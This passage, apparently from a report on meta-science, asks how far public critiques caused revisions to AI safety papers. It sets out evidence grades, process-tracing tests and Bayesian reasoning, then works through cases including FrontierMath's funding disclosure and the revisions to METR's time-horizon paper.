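| Run another or a different analysis | 43 | 37.2% |

Stephen concluded that review had a limited effect on content. Sixty percent of titles did not change at all, and about half of the abstracts stayed very similar. Measured by how often each word appears, 95% of full texts were nearly the same before and after review. However, the software removed all numbers before comparing the texts, so this measure would miss corrected figures. The responses to reviewers are better evidence. Authors readily added limitations and rephrased sentences but mostly declined to redo their analyses, so review was much more likely to produce caveats than to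 change the results behind a paper's main claim.

### What carries over to AI safety papers

Many AI safety papers go through the same conferences as the papers in *ARIES*, so the reviewer figures are probably a fair guide to how their authors respond to review. The arXiv version counts should apply too, since most AI safety papers are in the fields that Lin and colleagues and Zamaraeva and colleagues sampled.

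The rates of changed conclusions are harder to apply to AI papers because they all come from biology and medicine. A clinical trial usually has one planned main outcome and concludes that the treatment worked or didn't. The main claim of an AI paper is often less specific, which leaves more room to adjust it. Early COVID-19 trials also gained patients between versions, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the release of a new model.

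The choice of base rate can decide whether criticism seems to have had an effect. Suppose that claims changed in 6 of 30 criticised papers. If 5% of papers like these change their conclusions without criticism, about 1.5 of the 30 would have changed anyway, and the critics seem to have made a real difference. If the rate is 20%, 6 would have changed anyway, and there is no sign that the critics mattered. Both rates come from the same set of COVID-19 preprints, but the 5% rate includes papers that were never revised and the 20% rate leaves them out.

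A bigger gap is that none of these studies covers blog posts or system cards. Most such posts and cards have no outside reviewers who can demand changes before publication, so they could change much less often than arXiv papers. They could also change more often, since web pages are easy to edit.

The papers in a tally of AI safety results are also unusually prominent. A widely read paper gets more private emails, more attempts to reproduce it and more careful reviewers, any of which can lead to a revision. The ideal comparison would be equally prominent papers that nobody criticised in public, but there may be hardly any among the best-known AI safety results.

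## When a change can be credited to a critique

Base rates show roughly how many criticised papers would have changed anyway, but not which ones. Crediting one edit to one critic requires evidence about that case.

In a constructed example, a paper reports that a monitor, software that watches an AI system for harmful behaviour, caught 91% of 200 test attacks. On March 10 a blogger posts a list of 80 attacks that are copies of others in the set. The monitor caught every copy, so without them it caught 102 of 120 attacks, or 85%. A second version of the paper, submitted to arXiv on March 24, drops the 80 copies and reports 85%.

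Most readers would credit the blogger. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The critique came before the edit.
2. The authors knew of the critique.
3. The edit repairs the defect that the critique named.
4. No rival cause would have produced the same edit by then.

If nothing else would have produced this edit, the critique caused it. That means only that, without the blogger, the paper would still have claimed 91% on March 24. The authors might well have found the copies in July.

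### Testing the premises

Whether a critique could have caused a change depends on when the authors decided to make it, but outsiders usually see only when they submitted it. Suppose a blogger points out on March 10 that a paper counted duplicate attacks, and a second version with a corrected percentage appears two weeks later. That is plenty of time, since removing duplicates and recalculating a percentage takes an afternoon. If the second version also contains a new experiment with 300 paid participants, the authors almost certainly planned the experiment before March 10, and only the corrected percentage could be a response to the blogger. Records of the work can show whether the correction came before the critique. If the paper's code repository contains a cleaned list of attacks saved on March 8, the authors found the problem first. The blogger's post needs a reliable date too.

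It is harder to establish whether the authors knew of the critique, because few people announce what they have read. A reply to the blogger or a citation in the new version proves that they did. Silence proves little, since many authors read criticism without answering it. They also don't need to have read the post itself. If a journalist or a colleague passed the point on, the blogger is still its source. It is usually safe to assume the authors knew of a widely shared critique of a famous paper, but not of a comment that a dozen people saw.

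How well an edit can be matched to a defect depends on how specific the critic was. A complaint that the test is too small fits any later sentence about sample size, which most papers eventually include, while a list of 80 numbered attacks fits very few edits. Authors can also repair a defect in a way the critic never suggested, such as by replacing the whole test set. If the critic could repeat the objection word for word about the new version, the authors have not repaired the defect, however much they rewrote around it. Software is not yet a proven substitute for a careful reader here. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 27.0 out of 100 on D'Arcy and colleagues' linking test, and their expert scored 70.7.

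The biggest difficulty is ruling out other causes. Another cause is always possible, but only those that would have produced the same edit by the same date matter. A reviewer's request for clearer prose, for example, wouldn't explain a corrected error. The main alternatives also tend to leave traces. Reviewers' requests may be public on OpenReview, new data appears in the tables, and authors who found their own error often have a dated file or message from that day. Private feedback is harder to trace, because an email from a colleague may leave no public record except a name in the acknowledgments. Outsiders can never fully rule it out unless the authors explain the change.

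### Four tests from political science

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain a single war or government decision, because they can't rerun it under different conditions. With a method called process tracing, they judge competing explanations by individual pieces of evidence from inside the case. Stephen Van Evera divided such evidence into four tests, which David Collier later classified by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

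| Test | Must the explanation pass? | Is passing enough? | Example for the monitor paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The revision came within two weeks of the critique |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The authors submitted the revision after the blogger posted the list |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | The revision repeats a mistake that only the blogger made |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | A complete, dated log of the revision records the blogger's post as the only reason for dropping the copies |

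The time between a critique and a revision is weak evidence of whether the critique prompted the change. Many revisions appear within two weeks of a critique that didn't prompt them, and many authors who do respond take months.

The hoop test is named for the hoop an explanation must jump through to remain possible. If the authors submitted their revision on March 9, the blogger's March 10 post did not cause it, however similar the two are. If the post came first, the blogger may have prompted the change, but so may anyone else who might have spotted the duplicates.

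A smoking gun is evidence that would be unlikely unless the critique had influenced the revision. Suppose a blogger's list of duplicate attacks wrongly included three that only look like copies, and the paper's second version drops those three as well. Authors who had searched for duplicates themselves would probably not have made the same three errors. Most authors who respond to a critique will not leave a clue like that, so its absence is almost no evidence that the critique had no influence.

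Doubly decisive evidence is rare. A log of the revision comes close only if it is complete and the authors had no reason to tidy it afterwards. A strong case usually combines weaker tests. If the public reviews don't mention duplicates, the data is otherwise the same and the repository shows no fix before March 10, each finding weakens one rival explanation, and together they can make the blogger's critique the most likely cause even though the authors have said nothing.

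Which label applies depends on how reliable the evidence is. Checking that the critique came before the revision is a hoop test when both dates are reliable, but only a straw in the wind when the critique's only date is the one at the top of an editable blog post.

### How much a match in content adds

The four tests are a rough form of a calculation. An article in the political science newsletter *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) describes the scheme as drawing informally on Bayesian logic, which is about how new evidence should change a probability. With H for "the critique caused the edit" and E for a piece of evidence, Bayes' rule can be written as

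odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The vertical bar means "given that". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the evidence is if the critique caused the edit than if something else did. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change the odds that the critique caused the edit. Smoking-gun evidence has a very large ratio because P(E | not H) is close to zero.

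The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before checking dates or wording, a coder thinks there is a 20% chance that the blogger caused the revision of the monitor paper, or odds of 1 to 4. If the blogger did cause it, there is a 60% chance that the authors would submit it within two weeks of the critique. If something else did, the chance is 20%. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so a revision within two weeks raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Based on timing alone, it is still less likely than not that the blogger caused the revision.

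Next, the coder finds that the later version drops exactly the 80 attacks on the blogger's list. If the change was a response to the blogger, there is perhaps a 50% chance that it would take this form rather than, say, a new test. If it was not, the chance is perhaps 2%, since most other causes would have led to a different edit. The first chance is 25 times the second, and multiplying the earlier odds of 3 to 4 by 25 gives 75 to 4, or a probability of about 95%.

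A change that matches a vague critique is much weaker evidence of influence. If the blogger had written only that the test was too small, and the second version had only acknowledged this, the chance of seeing that change might be 50% if the critique influenced the revision and 25% if it didn't. The ratio is 2, which raises the probability of influence from 43% to 60%.

| Evidence added after the timing | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the critique caused the edit |
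|---|---|---|
| None, timing only | – | 43% |
| Vague match ("the test is small") | 2 | 60% |
| Exact match with the list of 80 | 25 | 95% |
| Exact match, but a coder thinks the authors could easily have found the copies themselves | 5 | 79% |
| Exact match, but a reviewer had already sent the authors the same list | 1.25 | 48% |

The 2% figure is the most open to dispute. Anyone who runs a competent duplicate check on these attacks will find the same 80 copies, so if the authors ran one, their edit would look exactly like a response to the blogger. Raising the 2% to 10% gives the 79% in the table. The more clear-cut an objective error is, the more people can find it independently, and the weaker an exact correction is as evidence of who found it. Mistakes and odd wording that appear in both the critique and the revision are better evidence, since two people are unlikely to arrive at them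 separately.

In the last row, the coder puts the chance of an exact match without the blogger at 40%, because the reviewer's list could have led to it. The match therefore adds almost no evidence that the blogger's critique caused the change.

The starting probability matters less when the match is specific. If the coder had started at 5% instead of 20%, the timing would have raised the probability to only 14%, but the exact match would then have raised it to 80%. Each ratio has to be estimated given the evidence already counted. If the authors posted the revision and an apology on the same day, treating each as separate evidence of a quick response would count the same fact twice.

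### Evidence grades

Nobody has measured the probabilities in that calculation for AI safety papers, and invented percentages would suggest false precision. The tally instead uses four grades that describe the kind of evidence linking a change to a critique.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stated by the authors | The authors connect this critique with this change in a revision note, changelog, reply or later post |
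| Matched in content | The authors don't explain the change, but it came after the critique and repairs the specific defect, and no record shows a rival cause that explains it equally well |
| Timing only | The change came after the critique and affects the same claim, but the match is vague or a documented rival explains it equally well |
| None | Nothing relevant changed, the change came first, or records show that something else caused it |

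A change can be credited to a critic only when the evidence is graded "stated by the authors" or "matched in content". The grade "timing only" is too weak, since in the worked example timing gave only a 43% probability that the blogger's critique led to the change, even with a generous starting estimate.

A change can be credited to a critique only if the authors link the two, as in "We removed 80 duplicates that Jane Doe reported." "We thank Jane Doe for helpful comments" isn't enough, because her comments may have been about something else. Authors occasionally also estimate how far a critic's objections moved their result, as happened with the forecast *AI 2027*.

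Even an author's acknowledgment that a critique led to a change is not proof, since authors can misremember or credit a critic out of politeness. But it is still useful evidence, because authors know things about their own revisions that outsiders can't reconstruct, and they have some reason not to admit that a stranger found the error.

### Which cases count

A document is useful for testing whether criticism changed anything only if its headline claim is about AI risk or safety and its authors posted it between 2023 and 2026. A measurement of what AI systems can do, such as a maths score, qualifies only if its authors present it as evidence about danger.

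The document must also have drawn a specific public critique. "The 80 copies inflate the score" is specific enough to count, but "This is fearmongering" is too vague. If several people made the same point, the report records the earliest dated version and counts the document only once.

Finally, readers must be able to compare versions, or a withdrawal must be documented. Papers that never changed also qualify, since an arXiv history with a single entry is good evidence that the text stayed the same. A company web page with no archived copies does not qualify, even if a critic says the earlier wording was worse.

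These rules are hard to apply evenly because some outcomes are much easier to find than others. Authors who announce a correction usually write a post about it, which critics then share. People have little reason to report that a paper stayed the same, and an unannounced edit is found only if someone compares the versions.

A search that finds some kinds of documents more easily than others can greatly overstate how many changed. Suppose that 100 AI safety documents drew specific criticism, and that 10 had an announced correction, 20 changed silently and 70 stayed the same. A search that finds 90% of the announced corrections, 30% of the silent changes and 20% of the unchanged documents would return 9, 6 and 14 documents respectively. Changed documents would then make up 15 of the 29 found, or 52%, when the true share is 30%. Announced corrections would make up 31% of the sample instead of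 10%, which would also make the evidence grades look better than they should.

The best remedy is to search for critiques first and then check whether each document changed. This helps only partly, since the critiques that turn up first in any search include some that are famous because the authors conceded. A tally built this way covers known cases and cannot show how often criticised papers change overall.

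### Three awkward cases

Suppose an anonymous conference reviewer and a blogger both report the duplicates. If the reviewer wrote first, the authors already had a reason to make the edit, so its match with the blogger's list is only weak evidence that the blog prompted it. The grade drops to "timing only" unless the authors credit the blogger. If the blogger wrote first, the reviewer may have got the point from the blog, which would make the blogger an indirect cause. Reviewers seldom say where they got a point, though, and without evidence of the source the grade is also "timing only".

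A reviewer's request and a critical blog post could both have contributed to a revision. The request might have led the authors to add a footnote, while public embarrassment over the blog post led them to change the abstract. Readers can sometimes separate the two by comparing what the reviewer asked for with what changed. If the reviewer asked only for a footnote and the abstract changed too, the request does not explain the whole edit.

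Some critics send the authors a draft before posting it. If the authors fix the paper on March 9 and the critic publishes on March 10, the public post gets no credit because the edit came first, even though the critic deserves it. The coder should record the critic's email as the cause if either side has disclosed it. Undisclosed emails will still be missed, which undercounts careful critics and favours those who post first and email later.

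In other cases a colleague objects to a draft, the authors publish it unchanged, and the colleague then makes the same objection in public. If the authors now revise the paper, the private comment is a weak rival explanation, because it did not lead them to change the draft. The difference is that other people can now see the objection. An edit that answers the public objection can keep the grade "matched in content".

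Authors sometimes deny that a critique led to a change. "We had already found this" is sometimes true, but people also say it when it is false. A dated record, if there is one, settles the question. The cleaned file from March 8 would support the authors' claim, and the grade would be "none". Without a record, the denial weakens the case for crediting the critic but does not outweigh a strong match. If the revision repeats the blogger's three mistaken deletions, the authors probably used the blogger's list. The grade stays at "matched in content", and the coder notes the denial beside it so that readers can disagree.

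### FrontierMath's funding disclosure

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and posted a paper on arXiv. The paper's first four versions did not mention OpenAI. Version 5, dated December 20, 2024, added the sentence "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." On the same day, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier system.

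Critics objected in January 2025 that Epoch AI had kept OpenAI's role from the public and from many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. By January 21, Meyer (2025) had covered the dispute for *Fortune* in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Someone who compared the two versions that week would have found that version 1 did not disclose OpenAI's role and version 5 did, and might naturally have concluded that the critics had forced the change.

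Online criticism did not prompt the sentence, which was already public a month before the uproar. Crediting the critics therefore fails the hoop test, and the evidence grade is "none". Critics could hardly have named the defect earlier, because the funding was confidential.

There is also a documented rival cause. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, its agreement required OpenAI's permission before it could disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement, received it ahead of the o3 announcement and then updated the paper. The arXiv timestamp fits this account because it is about seven hours before OpenAI's livestream. The calendar date alone would not have shown which came first. Epoch AI had an interest in telling the story this way, but the dates are enough to support the grade without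 its account.

The critics may still have prompted a fuller disclosure. The December sentence mentioned "support" but not what OpenAI had paid for or received. In a later post, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would see only the problems. Epoch AI wrote that it had not clarified these terms in December, and that its poor communication had led to "questions and concerns among contributors, researchers, and the public."

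That comes close to "stated by the authors", although Epoch AI did not name a particular critic and may have heard some of the concerns privately. But the post was a new web page, and its explanation of the terms is separate from the December edit to the paper. FrontierMath is not counted in any case, because Epoch AI presented it as a measure of mathematical ability, not as evidence about risk.

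### "On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models"

The story about *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) is more dramatic, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The paper surveys mathematical limits on learning from data that contains private information and fake users, and concludes that highly accurate large models probably cannot have strong security guarantees. In a short note of the same title on his website, Bjarnason wrote that the authors were "apparently" working for Google and "forced to tone down v1", and that they published version 2 after leaving the company. He gave no source.

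If this were true, the revision would be a good example of a rival cause, because the authors' claims would have changed when their employer no longer had a say. But a New York Times article, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, gives a different account. In January 2022 Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, publish a paper that used theorems to argue that the biggest models are especially vulnerable to attacks and privacy risks. He refused to make the substantial changes Google's reviewers asked for, released the paper through the École Polytechnique in France, and resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons.

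The article doesn't give the paper's title, but its description fits this one. Polytechnique Insights lists El Mahdi El Mhamdi as both an assistant professor at the École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google, and version 1 on arXiv has no Google affiliation. If the article is about this paper, he published version 1 because he would not tone the paper down.

The two versions give the "toned down" story little support. Version 1 was titled "SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models" ("SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey). Its abstract already called for slowing the race to build larger models, a call that the later abstract doesn't include. The new title does make a stronger claim, since "safety" is broader than "security" and "large" covers more models than "very large". Still, authors working under a gag would be unlikely to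 put "impossible" in the title and a call to slow the industry in the abstract.

The authors may still have softened some passage in the body because of Google's objections, or cut something before anyone saw it. Showing this would require the draft from before Google's review, or a statement from the authors that links a particular passage to the company's demands. Bjarnason's evidence is only that they left and then revised the paper. If the earlier event had been a critic's post instead of the resignation, the grade would be "timing only".

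The paper fails the inclusion rules regardless. Its authors posted it in 2022, and the pressure on them came from inside a company, so there was no public critique to prompt the revision.

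## One paper followed through its versions: METR's time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they could become. In March 2025 its researchers posted a paper on arXiv reporting that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had been doubling about every seven months. The graph of that trend spread well beyond the field, and forecasts such as *AI 2027* extrapolate the trend.

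The paper qualifies for the tally because its abstract ties the result to "dangerous capabilities" and critics have objected to it in detail. It also has a long public record: three arXiv versions, a conference paper, a web page of estimates with an update log, and several separate notes.

### What METR measured

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates it using 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are eight-hour machine learning projects from RE-Bench.

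Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks it had no human times and used researchers' estimates. Each model then tried each task about eight times. METR fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5.

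The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). When β is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's late-2025 model, METR reported a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is nearly eleven times shorter because the model's curve was unusually flat.

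A model can be much more likely to succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon than at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the current estimates, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

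The main claim comes from plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's estimate but leave the slope about the same.

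### The versions of the paper

| Version | Date | Title | Example in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv v1 | March 18, 2025 | "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, around 50 minutes |
| arXiv v2 | March 30, 2025 | Same | Same |
| NeurIPS 2025 paper | December 2025 | "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks" | o3, around 110 minutes |
| arXiv v3 | February 25, 2026 | Same as NeurIPS | In the PDF, o3, around 110 minutes; in the arXiv listing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, around 50 minutes |

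For eleven months v2 was the newest version on arXiv, so critics writing in December 2025 and January 2026 would have found the old title and the old example there.

The new title adds one word, changing "Long Tasks" to "Long Software Tasks". This weakens the claim by excluding tasks such as planning a wedding or running a clinical trial. The scope of the evidence did not change. The tasks had always come mostly from software and research, and the first abstract already ended with a forecast about "software tasks", so the new title matches the rest of the paper.

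Comparing abstracts across versions can mislead because the arXiv listing doesn't match the PDF. Kwa and colleagues replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with o3 in the NeurIPS abstract and the v3 PDF, but the arXiv listing still has the original sentence. A coder who compares only the listings will find no change, while one who compares the v1 listing with the v3 PDF will find that the headline time horizon more than doubled. That increase reflects the newer model, not a retraction of the earlier estimate, since METR's later tables put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 and then 60 minutes. Every version of the abstract gives the doubling time as "approximately every seven months."

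v3 looks unevenly updated. It gives the number of leading models as 12 in one place and 11 in another. For the arrival of AI with a one-month horizon, the introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, while the discussion gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. v3 also still describes the original 170 tasks, although when it appeared, METR's website had been using a larger set for four weeks and gave o3 a horizon of 121 minutes. v3 was probably the conference version of the paper, posted to arXiv.

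### The critics

One early critic of the paper had written tasks for the test. Their LessWrong post, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, was public by December 20, 2025, when a commenter elsewhere linked to it. One of the paper's authors replied under the post that the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive to make.

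The most specific complaint about the number of tasks came in *How to game the METR plot*, which was also public by December 20. The critic pointed out that nearly all frontier progress in 2025 had been between horizons of one and four hours, and that METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length, so one extra success moves the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. The critic concluded that nobody should use the plot to rank individual models, compare American with Chinese labs or set dates for powerful AI. The count of 14 came from METR's own public data, and the critic thanked METR for publishing it.

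By January 21, 2026, the online publication Transformer had published a broader criticism, *Against the METR graph*. Its two main objections were that the tasks are contrived and unrealistic, and that METR timed too few people and drew them from a biased sample of its own peers. The article credited METR with being open about the first problem but not the second. When readers answered that other benchmarks show the same trend, the critic replied in the comments that many of those benchmarks rely on guessed human times and that AI companies train their models specifically to do well on them.

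Kwa and colleagues had already raised the first objection in the paper, reporting that models did worse on "messier" tasks and that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. The paper had no equivalent test of how the people being timed were recruited.

A fourth critique concerned the shape of the trend. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, posted online in 2026, did not distinguish a constant exponential growth rate from a rising one. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who extended that analysis to allow for errors in the human times, fitted a trend with a bend in early 2024. The bent trend got 64% of the statistical weight against a straight line, which he called "a lean, not a clear win." METR still states on its web page that an exponential fits much better than a hyperbolic curve, one kind of curve with a rising growth rate.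 That comparison uses only models released up to March 2025, so it doesn't show what has happened since.

### The limitations note and Time Horizon 1.1

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on December 19, 2025, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It said in the announcement that it had too few long tasks to set a reliable upper limit and was already working on a new set. The announcement came at most a day before the earliest dated evidence of the post about the 14 tasks.

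On January 22, 2026, METR published a note on the limitations of time horizons by one of the paper's main authors. He mentioned "various criticisms" without naming any, and said he was writing because readers had overstated the precision of the results or drawn conclusions the evidence didn't support. He would not say whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He wrote that the number of tasks had been fine at first but was becoming a problem, because METR lacked tasks of two hours or more. He also said, in nearly the same words as the earlier LessWrong reply, that the team had done the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result.

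Some of the admissions concerned choices that few outsiders had noticed. METR had ignored failed human attempts, and counting them would increase the estimated task lengths. Averaging the human times in the ordinary way, instead of with a geometric mean, would raise them by about 25%. A colleague, Tom Cunningham, had pointed out that most of the longest tasks had no human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress had sped up in 2025. His private feedback is on record only because the author mentioned it.

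A week later, on January 29, METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and moved its testing to different software. The tasks it removed or changed were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with humans | 6 | 5 |
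| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

After METR added tasks, the doubling time since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR didn't retest the three oldest models and reused their old estimates. The recent trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

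The larger suite partly addressed the complaint about noise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the new suite was weaker on human timing. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 longest tasks in the original suite (43%), but on only 5 of the 31 longest in the new one (16%). The lengths of the rest are estimates, and these long tasks matter most for the newest models.

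### The regularisation mistake

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The method was supposed to find the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely. The code also subtracted a penalty, the square of β, which biased the fit toward flatter curves than the data supported. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but it had no good justification here.

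A hypothetical example shows why this mattered most for strong models. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. If β is 1, its curve falls to 50% at nine hours. If β is 0.8 and the curve still passes through the 90% point, it falls to 50% at nearly 16 hours. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, and there are few longer ones to limit its estimated horizon, so a flatter curve raises that horizon. For a weak model, which fails most tasks, a flatter curve lowers it. The real errors were much smaller than in this example because tasks of many lengths constrain the curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

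Six days earlier, in v3, Kwa and colleagues had written that their fit was "not sensitive to various hyperparameters such as regularization". They were describing the trend across models, which the correction changed less than it changed the newest models' scores. But every setting they tested included some regularization, so their check could not have shown what happens without it.

In a March 20 note for METR, Alexander Barry examined the remaining uncertainty, writing that finding one clear mistake raised the question of whether there were others. He tried 11 other ways of drawing the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5. Dropping the public tasks cut that model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the task lengths would lower it by perhaps 25 to 40%, though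 he was very unsure of that range. Most of his alternatives gave lower 50% horizons for recent models, and nearly all stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. Gus Hamilton had already fitted one of the 11 curves, a Weibull curve from survival statistics, to METR's data, and Barry linked to that analysis.

It is unclear whether a METR employee or an outsider who wrote to METR found the regularisation mistake. No name appears in Barry's note, the web page's update log or METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which lists only "a modelling error correction". None of the four critiques above is known to have mentioned the penalty.

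### Later criticism and the current estimates

The larger suite almost immediately became too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. A later critic made the same point in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, noting that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is plainly more capable. On May 8, 2026, METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

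The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian later refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings on the graph may not all represent the same amount of progress.

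On November 29, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reported an analysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, in the direction the January note had predicted. The trend could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

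METR's newest publication on time horizons, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, who led the work, also co-authored the original paper. The publication updates the plot with tasks that take people far longer and with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The summary gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but the 2025 paper reported seven.

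Critics still question the tasks' realism. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons than METR's chart does, and that the gap is growing. He credited METR with working on the problem, including in a report published the same day.

### Grading the changes

The new title first appeared in the conference paper. NeurIPS met in early December 2025 and its papers are final well before then, so the January article came too late to have prompted the change, and the post about the 14 tasks almost certainly did too. The HCAST contributor's notes may be older, but nothing connects them with the word "Software". Peer review is a more likely cause, because reviewers had assessed the version that introduced the new title. The acknowledgements had also listed 22 people who commented on drafts. Any of them could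 have suggested the change, and two, Ajeya Cotra and Rif A. Saurous, later joined METR. The evidence grade is "none".

The change to the abstract can also be explained without online criticism. OpenAI released o3 after v2, and METR used it as a newer example. Under the rule for new models, this counts as further analysis and goes under "added caveat". The abstract in the listing is unchanged.

Of METR's changes, the new task suite is the one critics have the best claim to have influenced. It added tasks, and it came about six weeks after the post about the 14 tasks. But METR had said by December 19 that the work was under way, and gave its own reason, which was that it lacked tasks long enough for the newest models. Nearly all of the 73 new tasks would also have needed quality checks before the January release. The suite also matches the critique only loosely, since the critic wanted more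 tasks between one and four hours and METR's stated priority was tasks of eight hours or more. The suite's grade is "timing only". The regularisation fix gets the same grade, because it followed months of criticism of the estimates but matched no specific objection. Its grade would rise to "stated by the authors" if METR named an outside reader who had reported the mistake in public.

The January note is harder to trace to criticism, and no single critic can be credited with it. Its author mentioned criticism and conceded the shortage of tasks that a critic had described a month before. But METR had already conceded it in December, and he was writing mainly for people who took the graph too literally. He also didn't address the charge, published in Transformer the day before, that METR had timed its own peers. In the March note, Barry used the same curve as Hamilton and linked to him. That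 match is specific, but the curve was one of 11, and Barry did not say he tried it because of Hamilton's work.

The November update includes more open-ended tasks, which critics had wanted because they found the original tasks unrealistic. But the original paper had already listed this weakness, and the old task suite could no longer measure the newest models, so this change is also "timing only".

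The paper counts once, as a claim change, because its title now claims less, but the change is not credited to any critic. The paper's central claim, the seven-month doubling time, has not changed since v1.

| Layer | Outcome | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Claim change: narrower scope, weaker | None |
| Abstract | Added caveat in the PDF (a newer model); unchanged in the arXiv listing | None |
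| Published estimates | Claim change, mixed: recent doubling times shortened and models' scores moved both ways in January 2026; recent scores fell in March | Timing only |
| Separate notes | Added caveats | Timing only for the January note; matched in content, at most, for one curve in the March note |

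## Results that were corrected or withdrawn

METR's seven-month doubling time stayed the same in every revision of the paper. Critics found errors that affected the headline number in two other widely read documents, one on changes in ChatGPT and one on when AI will overtake human programmers. Both teams corrected the number without withdrawing their work.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

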